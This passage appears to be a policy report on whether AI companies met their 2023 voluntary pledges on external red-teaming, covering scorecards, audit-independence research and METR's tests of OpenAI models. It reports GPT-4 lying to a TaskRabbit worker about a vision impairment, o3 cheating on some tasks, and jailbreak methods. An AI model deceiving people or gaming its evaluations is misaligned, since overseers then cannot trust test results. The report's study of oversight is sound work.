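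Zach Stein-Perlman similarly told Transformer, for its own one-year review, that he thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Microsoft and Meta, for example, did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk listed in commitment 1. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tests for autonomous cyber capabilities, which one could see as a precursor to self-copying. The article also mentioned a report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o.

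Grant Fergusson of EPIC said that even when a company claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know the results or exactly what the company had tested for. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not think the country could rely on voluntary testing indefinitely and expected it to eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

The Biden administration was happier with the companies. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in September 2024 that they had kept their promise to publish a model card with each major new system, showing the tests they had done and how the system performed. Amy Miller (2024) quoted him in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, an article for the news service MLex, and collected updates from the original signatories. The companies told her that they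 were running internal and external tests before release, though Inflection gave only a general statement. She noticed that none used the word "audit". The omission suggests how they understood external testing, but it isn't evidence of a broken pledge, because they had never promised audits.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check of the pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the White House text, and scored all 16 signatories on each, for a total of 480 scores. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They collected each company's model cards, technical reports, blog posts and policies, then ran a standard query through the AI search service Perplexity for each company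 on each indicator and read the results.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the others until it reached agreement. Because the questions were yes-or-no, some of the initial agreement could be due to chance. If each scorer had passed companies about 53% of the time, the final average, the two would have agreed on about half the pairs by chance (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50), so their actual agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues thought the vague wording of the pledges was a main cause of the disagreement. They published a reason for every final score, so readers can judge the doubtful ones.

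The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, or four indicators, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

The overall average makes the record on testing look better than it was. Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking, largely because those whose main models do not produce sound or images passed automatically. They averaged about 35% on the three red-teaming indicators, and Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce scored zero.

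The paper also has a few slips. It gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. The difference matches three automatic passes that the researchers gave Palantir in their tables, on the grounds that it does not build frontier models. They apparently left these passes out of the average in the abstract. The discrepancy does not affect the scores on testing, but one of those has a separate problem, described below.

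### Who passed on outside testing

Four indicators bear most directly on the testing promises. Three are whether a company documented internal red-teaming, whether it documented external red-teaming, and whether its red-teaming covered every risk named in commitment 1. The fourth, under commitment 6, is whether it published the results of adversarial testing. Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce failed all four. The other 11 companies scored as follows.

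| Company | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | All named risks | Results published | Evidence on outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Biosecurity experts; public challenge |
| OpenAI | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | A network of experts that OpenAI set up |
| Nvidia | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Public challenge only |
| Google | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | A few outside groups; public challenge |
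| Meta | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Outside experts; public challenge |
| Microsoft | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Unclear whether outsiders tested its models |
| Amazon | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | External red-teaming mentioned, not described |
| Cohere | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Public challenge only |
| Scale AI | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Public challenge only |
| Stability AI | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Public challenge only |
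| IBM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | A hired firm, its work not described |

Four of the eight companies that received a passing score for external red-teaming did so only because they took part in the public challenge at DEF CON in August 2023. Taking part is weak evidence that a company kept its promise to have a detailed testing regime for every major release. The challenge took place before Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI released the models on which the researchers scored them. Stability AI's model was also an image generator, a different kind of system from the ones people attacked at the conference.

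IBM, by contrast, hired an outside company to attack its main family of models, Granite, but still failed because it did not explain how the attacks were carried out. Salesforce reported two external exercises and failed for much the same reason. Apple and Inflection had also mentioned outside red-teamers. Requiring a description seems reasonable for judging disclosure, but it means a company could pass with one well-publicised event while another failed because it poorly described a real testing contract.

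A pass is even less informative about independence. None of the 30 indicators covers who selected the outsiders, who paid them, or whether they could publish what they found, so Fenwick, the invented company, would lose no marks for requiring its two virologists to stay silent. OpenAI passed because of a network it had launched itself, and Cohere passed because of a conference where anyone could queue for a turn. Cohere's evidence shows more independence in who selects the testers, but both companies got the same mark.

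A fail also doesn't prove that no testing took place. Amazon and Microsoft were among the companies that told Miller they ran external tests, yet both failed on external red-teaming. The researchers recorded that they had found no relevant evidence for Amazon, but in explaining another of its scores, they noted that the company reported using external red-teaming. The stated reason for the fail is therefore wrong, though the fail may still be right under their criteria, since Amazon seems not to have described the exercise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from commitment 6, the companies had not promised to tell the public how they were keeping the pledges, so a company could comply without leaving any public evidence.

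That excuse does not apply to the results of adversarial testing, because the companies had promised to publish them. Only five of the 16 companies passed. Google's technical report on Gemini described three types of external testing but gave no results. Meta described its methods for testing Llama 3.3, also without results. Buchanan was right that companies published documents about their models, and all 16 reported on capabilities. But most signatories left out the results a reader would need to judge the testing, which was Fergusson's complaint.

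A failing score here does not always mean that a company broke its pledge, because the researchers scored each company's flagship model and some of these may have been outside the pledges' scope. The July signatories promised reports only on models stronger than the industry frontier, so Meta could argue that Llama 3.3 was not covered. A company could also pass the measure for publishing results with results that did not come from outsiders. IBM and Microsoft both passed that measure but failed the one for external red-teaming.

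### Coverage of risks, government and bounties

Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator for covering all the named risks. Amazon and Meta lost the point over self-copying and the effects of tool use, and Google over tool use alone. OpenAI's pass looks solid, because the researchers found all the risk areas in its account of external red-teaming for its o1 model. Anthropic's pass is more doubtful, because the stated reason lists national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use, over which other companies lost the point. The researchers do, however, credit Anthropic elsewhere in the tables with publishing evaluations of self-copying.

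Only the same two companies received a passing score for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues did not count membership in the institute's consortium, which included every signatory, because they found no evidence that companies used it to share such information.

Companies averaged 34.4% on what the researchers call third-party reporting, which covers the bounties in commitment 4, not reports by outside evaluators. One of its two indicators is for setting up a new bounty, contest or prize, and the other is for adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme. The companies had promised to do one or the other, not both. Eight of the 16 did at least one and so arguably kept the pledge, though five of those eight received only half marks. The average therefore understates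 compliance with the commitment's wording. The other eight had no qualifying programme and scored zero, which is still a surprising number for a promise that was easy to keep. Wang and colleagues connected the low scores with earlier research on outsiders' fear of legal reprisal.

The sources contradict each other about OpenAI's bounty. Stein-Perlman said in 2024 that it excluded problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for a programme that they said did include model issues, citing a company document from 2023. The document predates his comment, so a later change to the programme does not obviously explain the difference. Stein-Perlman also said that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and cases where a model helps with misuse. Wang and colleagues still gave Microsoft full marks.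 A company can satisfy the indicators with any bounty that covers AI in some way, even if it does not pay for the discoveries that matter most for safety.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of the pledges, because a company with a high score may have been doing the same things before July 2023, as OpenAI was with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies making such pledges in future publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they did for each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it.

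### The AI Safety Index in 2026

A later scorecard does cover the testers' ties to the companies. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded it. The index is not a test of the 2023 pledges. Only four of the nine companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had signed them, and 12 of the 16 signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft, are missing from the index.

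The experts gave each company one grade for risk assessment, based on six indicators. Three of the six cover the involvement of outsiders: whether third parties review the company's own safety evaluations, whether unaffiliated experts get meaningful access to a model before release, and whether the company offers bounties for flaws in model behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each received a C+. OpenAI was slightly ahead, partly because of the variety of its external testing. Meta received a D+, and the other five companies, none of them a signatory, received a D- or an F.

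The panel found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, either through an audit of its internal tests or through an outside assessment. Reviewers wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" and that Google DeepMind had "no formal audit". The index credits Anthropic under a different heading for committing to third-party audits in its published safety framework, while the risk assessment grade concerns what a company has carried out.

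The panel also found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their external testers, which it regarded as a limit on independence. Other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were independent in governance or free to publish. Pay and freedom to publish were two of the critics' main concerns in 2023. The public record now contains at least a partial answer on pay for the leading developers, but outsiders still mostly do not know whether testers can publish. The panel had no way to tell whether undisclosed contracts were generous or restrictive.

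The Future of Life Institute obtained some of this information through a survey it sent the companies in April 2026, which included new questions on each outside evaluator's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on the company. All four signatories in the index replied, as did the Chinese developer Z.ai. Nobody could check the answers independently, and the institute acknowledges that it had to assume official company reports were truthful.

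There are other reasons to be cautious about the grades. Each expert could weight the six indicators as they liked, so there is no separate grade for external testing, and the C+ for the three leaders mixes it with the quality of their internal work. The panel also had prior views on the subject. One member, Stuart Russell, had asked Congress in 2023 to require third-party testing. A company's overall grade, though not its risk assessment grade, also depends partly on whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

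The evidence behind the grades is arguably more useful than the grades, and it suggests that disclosure has improved since 2024. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the institute's staff could list outside testers by name, including the research groups SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research and American and British government institutes. Some outside researchers received versions that refused fewer requests, which is better access than ordinary customers get. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the staff mostly recorded unnamed "third-party evaluators", so readers cannot look into those testers' ties to the company. The index also credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Two years earlier, Stein-Perlman had complained that Meta's bounty programme excluded misuse.

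The 2023 pledges may have had little to do with these improvements. State laws in California, New York and Illinois, some of them not yet in force, require large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. That is a fair reading of the index as a whole, but the weakened promises it describes are mainly ones to pause development when a model becomes too dangerous. The panel did not report a similar retreat on external testing.

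It did find a problem with timing. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its external tests took place relative to its own internal use of a model, and it indicated that outsiders finished testing only after the model had been used broadly inside the company. This is compatible with the 2023 pledges, which required testing only for public releases. But the outsiders' findings came too late to protect against problems during that internal use, and outsiders don't know whether the other companies followed the same order.

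## What research says about testers chosen by the company they test

A tester who hopes to work for a company again has reason to find less, ask for less and publish less. Suppose Fenwick, the invented company, has hired the same two virologists for three releases in a row. On the fourth, their week of testing ends when they have only half explored a worrying line of questions. They could ask for another week, which would delay the launch, or write up what they have. They know, without any threat from Fenwick, that other virologists would welcome the fee and the early look at the model.

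A company can get much the same result even if its testers never soften their findings. Honest experts disagree about how much help from a model counts as dangerous. If Fenwick keeps rehiring the testers whose reports it found easy to accept, it will end up with those who set a higher threshold for danger.

The scorecards mostly recorded whether outsiders took part, so they could not detect either effect. Researchers have measured such effects in other industries, where someone can recheck the inspector's work. Research on AI is less direct and mostly concerns how companies set up their tests.

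### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence is a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to do the audits. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

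The scheme had formal safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

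The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system that differed from the old one in four ways.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for this work, returned unannounced and re-measured a random 20% of the readings. They usually did so within a couple of weeks.
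- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' emissions. "Just under the limit" in the table means 75% to 100% of the limit.

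| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-measurements of particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants were over the limit for airborne particles, while re-measurements showed that 59% were. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the table shows that some auditors kept reporting readings suspiciously close to the limit.

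Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This weakens the defense that a company's chosen testers can be trusted because they have integrity, since the same people may report differently when someone else hires them.

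The plants also responded by lowering their average pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Almost all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, sometimes by cutting off their electricity.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. They thought the parts depended on one another, because re-measurement alone would be a weak incentive if a reputation for leniency still won customers, and higher pay alone would give auditors no reason to do better work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

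### How far the result carries over to AI

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, drew lessons for AI from audits in other fields. They cited a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, apparently this one, as showing that auditors are more accurate when the audited firm does not pay them. But the trial also changed three other things, so its result can't be attributed to payment alone. They also described the central pool as government money, whereas Duflo and colleagues had raised the funds for the study. The experiment is therefore little evidence of whether a government would keep paying for such a system.

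A bigger difficulty is that some AI testing is harder to check than a pollution reading, which can be compared with a second reading. If an institute runs a fixed set of questions on a fixed version of a model, another team with the same access can run them again and compare the scores. But the virologists improvise during their week at Fenwick. If a second pair found more, they might have been more honest, or just more skilled or luckier.

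The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant. The 2023 pledges gave nobody similar power over a model. More accurate testing would still have helped a company that wanted to fix its model, but companies would not have faced the pressure that apparently made the dirtiest plants clean up.

Random assignment also requires enough testers who can replace one another. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the reformed system than it could take. Far fewer groups can judge whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and their expertise differs. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, and longer assignments might also suit AI testing.

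There is also reason to expect AI testers to behave better than Gujarat's auditors. When a market has only a few auditors, each has a reputation to protect, even if the client hires them. A well-known research group has more to lose from one embarrassing miss than an obscure firm selling cheap audits. The researchers acknowledged this effect but thought recent American history showed it was not enough without regulatory oversight.

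The Gujarat experiment shows that certified, technically competent inspectors can produce badly misleading reports when the inspected party hires them, and that better incentives can correct much of this. It does not estimate how often AI testers do the same, so the 29% figure does not apply to AI. If AI testers do mislead, they are unlikely to invent results as some of the Gujarat auditors did. They could instead do real work but stop a little early, which is harder to catch.

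### Inspectors in other industries

Studies of other inspectors suggest the same thing, though the evidence is less clear. According to the review by Raji and colleagues, car owners tend to choose lenient inspectors and are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that fails their vehicle. This is the sorting effect described above, which can occur without collusion. Financial auditors also did worse work when a client had shown interest in buying other services from them later. A hired red-teamer who hopes for a longer contract is in a similar position.

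Familiarity can have its own effect. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. But inspectors who know a business well may also find things a newcomer would miss, and the evidence on forcing auditors to rotate is mixed. Commercial ties may not always do harm, either. In one study, the chance to sell other services seemed to lower the quality of ordinary company audits but not of expert reports prepared for takeover targets.

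Raji and colleagues also compared 13 existing audit schemes. Ten used third parties, and in six of those the inspected business chose and paid the auditor. The six include checks on children's products, organic food and company accounts. The comparison gives AI companies a reasonable defence for picking their own testers, because the practice is quite normal.

In all six of those schemes, however, an official body must accredit the auditors. Nearly all the schemes compared also have specific standards, and every one gives auditors some access to confidential information. The 2023 pledges provided none of these things. Raji and colleagues warned that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences.

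Researchers gave two examples from companies that sell AI hiring tools. HireVue commissioned an audit from a consulting firm, ORCAA, controlled its scope, and handled all public communication about the results. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics helped its auditors frame the questions they would ask, in what the auditors called a "cooperative audit". These cases show how much control a company can keep while still announcing an outside audit, but they do not show that either audit reached the wrong conclusion.

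Independence doesn't guarantee a good test either. The government's standards institute, NIST, did not depend on fees from the companies whose facial recognition systems it regularly tested, but for years it did not measure how accuracy varied between demographic groups. Outside researchers exposed these differences first, in an audit called Gender Shades. NIST later reported that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

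### What published red-teaming exercises have in common

None of the studies discussed here is a Gujarat-style experiment on AI red-teaming. The closest substitute is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, in which Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared six publicly described exercises. The developers ran five of them, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was the public exercise at DEF CON. The researchers found the cases through published reports and news stories, so they did not treat them as a representative sample.

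The teams in these exercises were hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, or language models set to attack other models. The type of team strongly affected what it could find. Crowd members had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to pursue whatever was easy to break, which left harder kinds of attack untested. Experts had more freedom and time, and in two cases testing lasted six or seven months before release. Most teams could use a model only through its programming interface, though some experts received versions without the usual safeguards.

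The testers found problematic behaviour in all six cases, and no developer decided against release. This is only weak evidence that the tests were for show, because a developer can fix a problem and then reasonably release the model. But outsiders often could not tell whether the fix had worked, because the published accounts gave too little detail. Feffer and colleagues also pointed out that employees may never recommend blocking a release, because doing so conflicts with their interests. Outside testers may be more willing to recommend it, but they usually have no power to block a release themselves.

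Only three of the six exercises led to the publication of specific harmful outputs. Anthropic published the most, releasing a full set of 38,961 attacks on an early model. Organisers often disclosed crowdworkers' pay but not experts' pay, which is more useful for judging independence.

These differences make the results hard to compare. Suppose one company reports that its red team broke a model in 5% of attempts and a rival reports 20%. The rival's model may be worse, or its testers may have had more time, tested a version with fewer safeguards, or counted more responses as failures. A reader cannot tell which without those details. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* therefore lists questions for organisers to answer, such as which version they tested, how they chose the team, how much risk they would accept, and who would see the report.

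Anthropic's early exercise also showed how pay can shape what testers look for. The company asked crowdworkers to make the model behave badly, and some found shortcuts that raised their earnings. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe workers who asked for an insulting term for some group that began with a given letter, then kept changing the group and the letter. The workers were not going easy on Anthropic, since they produced plenty of successful attacks, but the company learned little new from many of them.

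### What hired testers said about their work

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report, draws on 26 interviews with practitioners and participants and on observation of three public events. The nonprofits Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance produced it. The Alliance had helped host the DEF CON exercise. Most of the interviews the report quotes took place in the second half of 2023, so they are better evidence of practice around the time of the pledges than of practice now.

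Developers often paid their red-teamers and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Many people in the field thought this necessary, since testers deserve pay and a company will not show unfinished work to someone who might publish it. But Singh and colleagues found that contracted testers often chose not to raise a safety issue with the company that had hired them, because the agreements might then stop them from speaking about it publicly.

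Company control can limit what the company learns as well as distort what the public learns, because a tester who wants to stay free to speak may tell the company less. Fenwick's virologists, for example, might notice that the model also gives alarming advice about poisons, which is outside their assignment. If one of them plans to write about chatbots and poisons next year, the safest course is to say nothing to Fenwick now. The report does not give the number of testers who did this, but companies themselves should want to avoid this effect of confidentiality.

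Some interviewees also saw pay as a problem. Philip (a pseudonym), an AI policy expert, suggested that government and charitable foundations should fund red-teamers, because pay from the developer creates a conflict of interest. Emma, an academic who had worked for several companies, described the arrangement as largely beneficial to both sides. She also said she did not depend on the work for a living, which probably made it easier for her to be blunt. A freelancer who depends on each contract may have a very different experience.

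Singh and colleagues noted that auditors and red-teamers disagree about what "independent" means, which may explain some of the confusion around the pledges. Auditors take it to mean freedom from conflicts of interest with the organisation they examine. Red-teamers, whose tradition comes from the armed forces and computer security, mean independence of mind. They should be free to question the organisation's assumptions, even though they often work inside it and expect to help it improve. A company could sincerely call its contractors independent in the red-teamers' sense while its critics assumed the auditors' sense.

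Independence in the red-teamers' sense is suitable for finding faults, because a team that understands the company may know where to look. It is much less suitable for assuring the public that a model is safe, yet the 2023 commitments used the same exercise for both purposes.

Other interviewees worried about competence. Zhì, an expert on AI governance, complained that companies were recruiting people with no background in testing and asked why anyone should trust their results. Doctors and other specialists, however, said that AI engineers often fail to notice when a model gives bad advice in the specialists' fields. Both complaints are plausible, and an independent funder would have to deal with them as much as a company does.

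A language model can attack another model far more often than a person can, and it has no contract to lose. But the company still controls the scope of the test if it selects the attacking model, decides what it should look for and sets the rule for counting a success. Sam, who worked on responsible AI in industry, asked Singh and colleagues how anyone would know that the attacking model was working properly.

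### What a tester cannot learn from a chat window

Black-box access limits what even a completely independent tester can learn. The tester can show that a model is able to give a dangerous answer by finding one, but can't rule out dangerous answers after seeing a thousand harmless ones, because the possible questions are practically unlimited.

Refusals are especially hard to interpret. Suppose Fenwick's virologists ask the model how to make a virus more transmissible and get a refusal. The model may be unable to answer, or a safeguard may be blocking an answer it could otherwise give. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the safeguard. If Fenwick also supplied a version without safeguards, the virologists could ask it the same question and find out whether the model can answer.

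Testers with access to a model's internals can run further tests. The literature survey in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* describes researchers who compared a model's internal activity before and after safety training, then used the difference to make the trained model produce toxic text. Others used large amounts of computing power to search for strings of characters that defeat a model's refusals. Attackers who download a model can try such methods for as long as they like, so a tester with only a chat window may underestimate what attackers could do. This problem is most serious for models whose weights the developer will publish, because the developer cannot take them back.

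The case for giving testers full access is weaker for models that stay on the company's servers, because most outsiders will never have more access than the tester had, and handing over the weights risks theft. The company could let testers run the deeper checks on its own machines, but it would then control the test conditions.

Testers' access to documents matters as well as their access to a model's weights. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of factory audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The auditors missed several major violations, according to the analysis, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance. An AI company could do something similar without lying by showing testers only the training records and internal results that support its case. A tester with access only to a chat window would not know which other records to ask for.

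Testing before release also gives the company time to prepare. In a study of 205 English hospitals, also cited by Raji and colleagues, patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. A surprise inspection of an unreleased model is hardly possible because the company has to provide access. After release, testers could at least check that the model on sale behaves like the one they examined.

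### Testers nobody invited

Researchers who study a product without the company's invitation avoid most of these conflicts of interest. But they usually need an account, and the company's terms of use may forbid the behaviour red-teaming involves. A researcher who tries to get weapons advice out of a chatbot can look like a customer who wants that advice. The company may close the account, which would end the study, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit.

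Raji and colleagues collected cases that give fears of legal retaliation some basis. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements. Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs. These cases predate ChatGPT and none involved a chatbot, so they provide little evidence of how often AI developers threaten researchers now. But even a rare threat can deter a graduate student without legal support.

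Restrictive terms fail to deter many people. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, large numbers of people were using social media to share ways to defeat its safeguards, and many were doing it for fun. A careful academic with a reputation and a grant has more to lose, so restrictive terms may discourage the most useful testers while having little effect on anyone else.

Something similar happened in computer security, where companies and government agencies once tended to threaten hackers who reported flaws. According to Singh and colleagues, that changed by the early 2010s, when firms such as Google and Facebook began to pay bounties for reports. Bounties made it safer to report a flaw, but the company still set the terms.

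### The public exercise at DEF CON

The exercise at DEF CON 31 in August 2023 contrasts with testing by hired teams because the developers gave up some of their control. Three outside groups, AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, hosted it. The White House had announced in May that leading developers would take part. Participants competed for points, as in a hacking contest.

Anyone at the conference could join, so the crowd included people a company looking for experts would probably have overlooked. One community college student asked a model about her small home town in India and got a general answer with no specifics. That failure is minor compared with giving weapons advice, but her question came from her own experience, and few hired specialists would have thought to ask it.

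The organisers' fixed list of challenges limited the scope, even though it did not come from a single company. Paras, a responsible AI practitioner who spoke to Singh and colleagues, found such lists helpful for checking known problems but noticed that people tend to fall back on them, even when the organisers invite them to look further. Participants also had only black-box access, and their slots were far too short for something like the virologists' task.

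The organisers published a report and an open set of conversations in 2024, months after the event, and used the data that year for a bounty programme. The delay made the findings less useful for judging the newest models, but other researchers could read the attacks, which they could not do with most of the exercises that developers ran.

DEF CON therefore did well on choice of testers and publication, but poorly on time and depth of access. Hired experts have tended to have the opposite strengths. Feffer and colleagues found that none of their six cases combined a large, openly recruited group with broad instructions and generous resources. Such a group would need specialists to judge its more technical findings, and someone other than the developer would have to pay for it.

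## What happened in tests that the companies arranged

METR, the nonprofit whose researcher asked for "assessments with teeth" in 2024, has tested OpenAI's models repeatedly since before the 2023 pledges. Its accounts, press reports and OpenAI's own documents show reasonably well how the terms of outside testing changed. Testers gained better access and wrote more openly about the restrictions on them, but OpenAI still chose the testers, largely set the scope and kept some say over what they published. It is much harder to tell whether the tests changed what any company did.

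### GPT-4 in early 2023

METR was then ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center in California. The team OpenAI picked had close ties to the company, because its head, Beth Barnes, had been a researcher there for three years before leaving in the summer of 2022. But according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she left partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests for AI, and she described herself as one of the company's most openly critical employees.

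OpenAI described the test in the system card it published with GPT-4 in March 2023. The company had given ARC early access to find out whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code and pass work to copies of itself, then set it tasks such as deceiving a particular person with a fake email and installing a language model on a new server. In an episode that later became famous, the model tried to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

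ARC found early versions of the model ineffective at copying themselves, but it never had access to the version OpenAI released. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), which might have made it more capable. The system card disclosed both limits and said the released version was better in ways relevant to the earlier versions' failures. It also said that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning, but OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

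That decision may well have been reasonable, given how badly the early versions did. But after the pledges, Ee and O'Brien worried that outsiders might test a different model from the one on sale, and this had already happened at one signatory.

OpenAI reported that red-teaming by more than 50 outside experts led it to collect extra training data so that GPT-4 would more reliably refuse to explain how to make dangerous chemicals. ARC's test was part of the same effort, but OpenAI did not credit it with any change to the model.

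### GPT-4o in May 2024

The launch of GPT-4o was an early test of whether companies would keep the pledges under deadline pressure. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the model's internal safety testing into one week. Transformer repeated an unnamed whistleblower's complaint that staff had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

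That week was for the company's own tests. OpenAI's system card describes a longer effort by outsiders. More than 100 red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI released the text version on 13 May, roughly ten weeks into this work. The testing after that launch was not necessarily too late, because much of the work concerned voice features that had not yet reached the public.

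Outsiders therefore had more time than the employees whose tests were supposed to inform the decision to launch. This is a problem for the view that external red-teaming is the main protection, because the weak point seems to have been inside the company, where an outside tester who looked only at the model would not have noticed it. The public learned of the rush because someone talked to a newspaper.

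OpenAI published the system card in August, nearly three months after the text release. The pledges set no deadline for these reports, but a report published after millions of people have begun using a model does little to help anyone decide whether to use it.

The card describes a failure in which the model suddenly shouted "No!" during a recorded conversation and went on talking in a voice resembling the red-teamer's. OpenAI limited the model to a few preset voices and added software to detect any departure from them. The card doesn't make clear whether the recording prompted these safeguards or OpenAI had already planned them. Outsiders often face this problem when they try to trace a change back to a test.

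### Two OpenAI releases in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models, when earlier ones had been given several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

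Both claims could be true. Automated tests can run through a fixed set of questions much faster than people can. It is less clear that they can replace a second month of testing by a person, which is when one GPT-4 tester noticed something new.

METR's account of the reasoning model o3, published when OpenAI released it a few days after the newspaper's story, gave some support to the complaint. METR had three weeks with o3 and a smaller model, which is more than "days", but still described the time as relatively short. It said it had been able to try only simple software for turning the model into an agent, and it expected that more effort would have brought out better performance. It also caught o3 cheating on a small share of its tasks. METR warned that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risks.

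METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, gives more detail about the terms. In an opening note on independence, METR wrote that it had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published text because METR had received sensitive information.

The second of those terms gave the company control over publication, the last of the five questions about independence. METR could disclose the restriction, which is somewhat reassuring because readers then know to be careful. But they cannot compare the approved text with what METR would otherwise have written.

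In return, METR learned things it could not have found out from a chat window. It read the model's reasoning traces, the notes a model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI also gave it a series of assurances, including these:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the capabilities METR was measuring.
- Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.
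- It had shared any internal tools or techniques known to improve the model's performance drastically.

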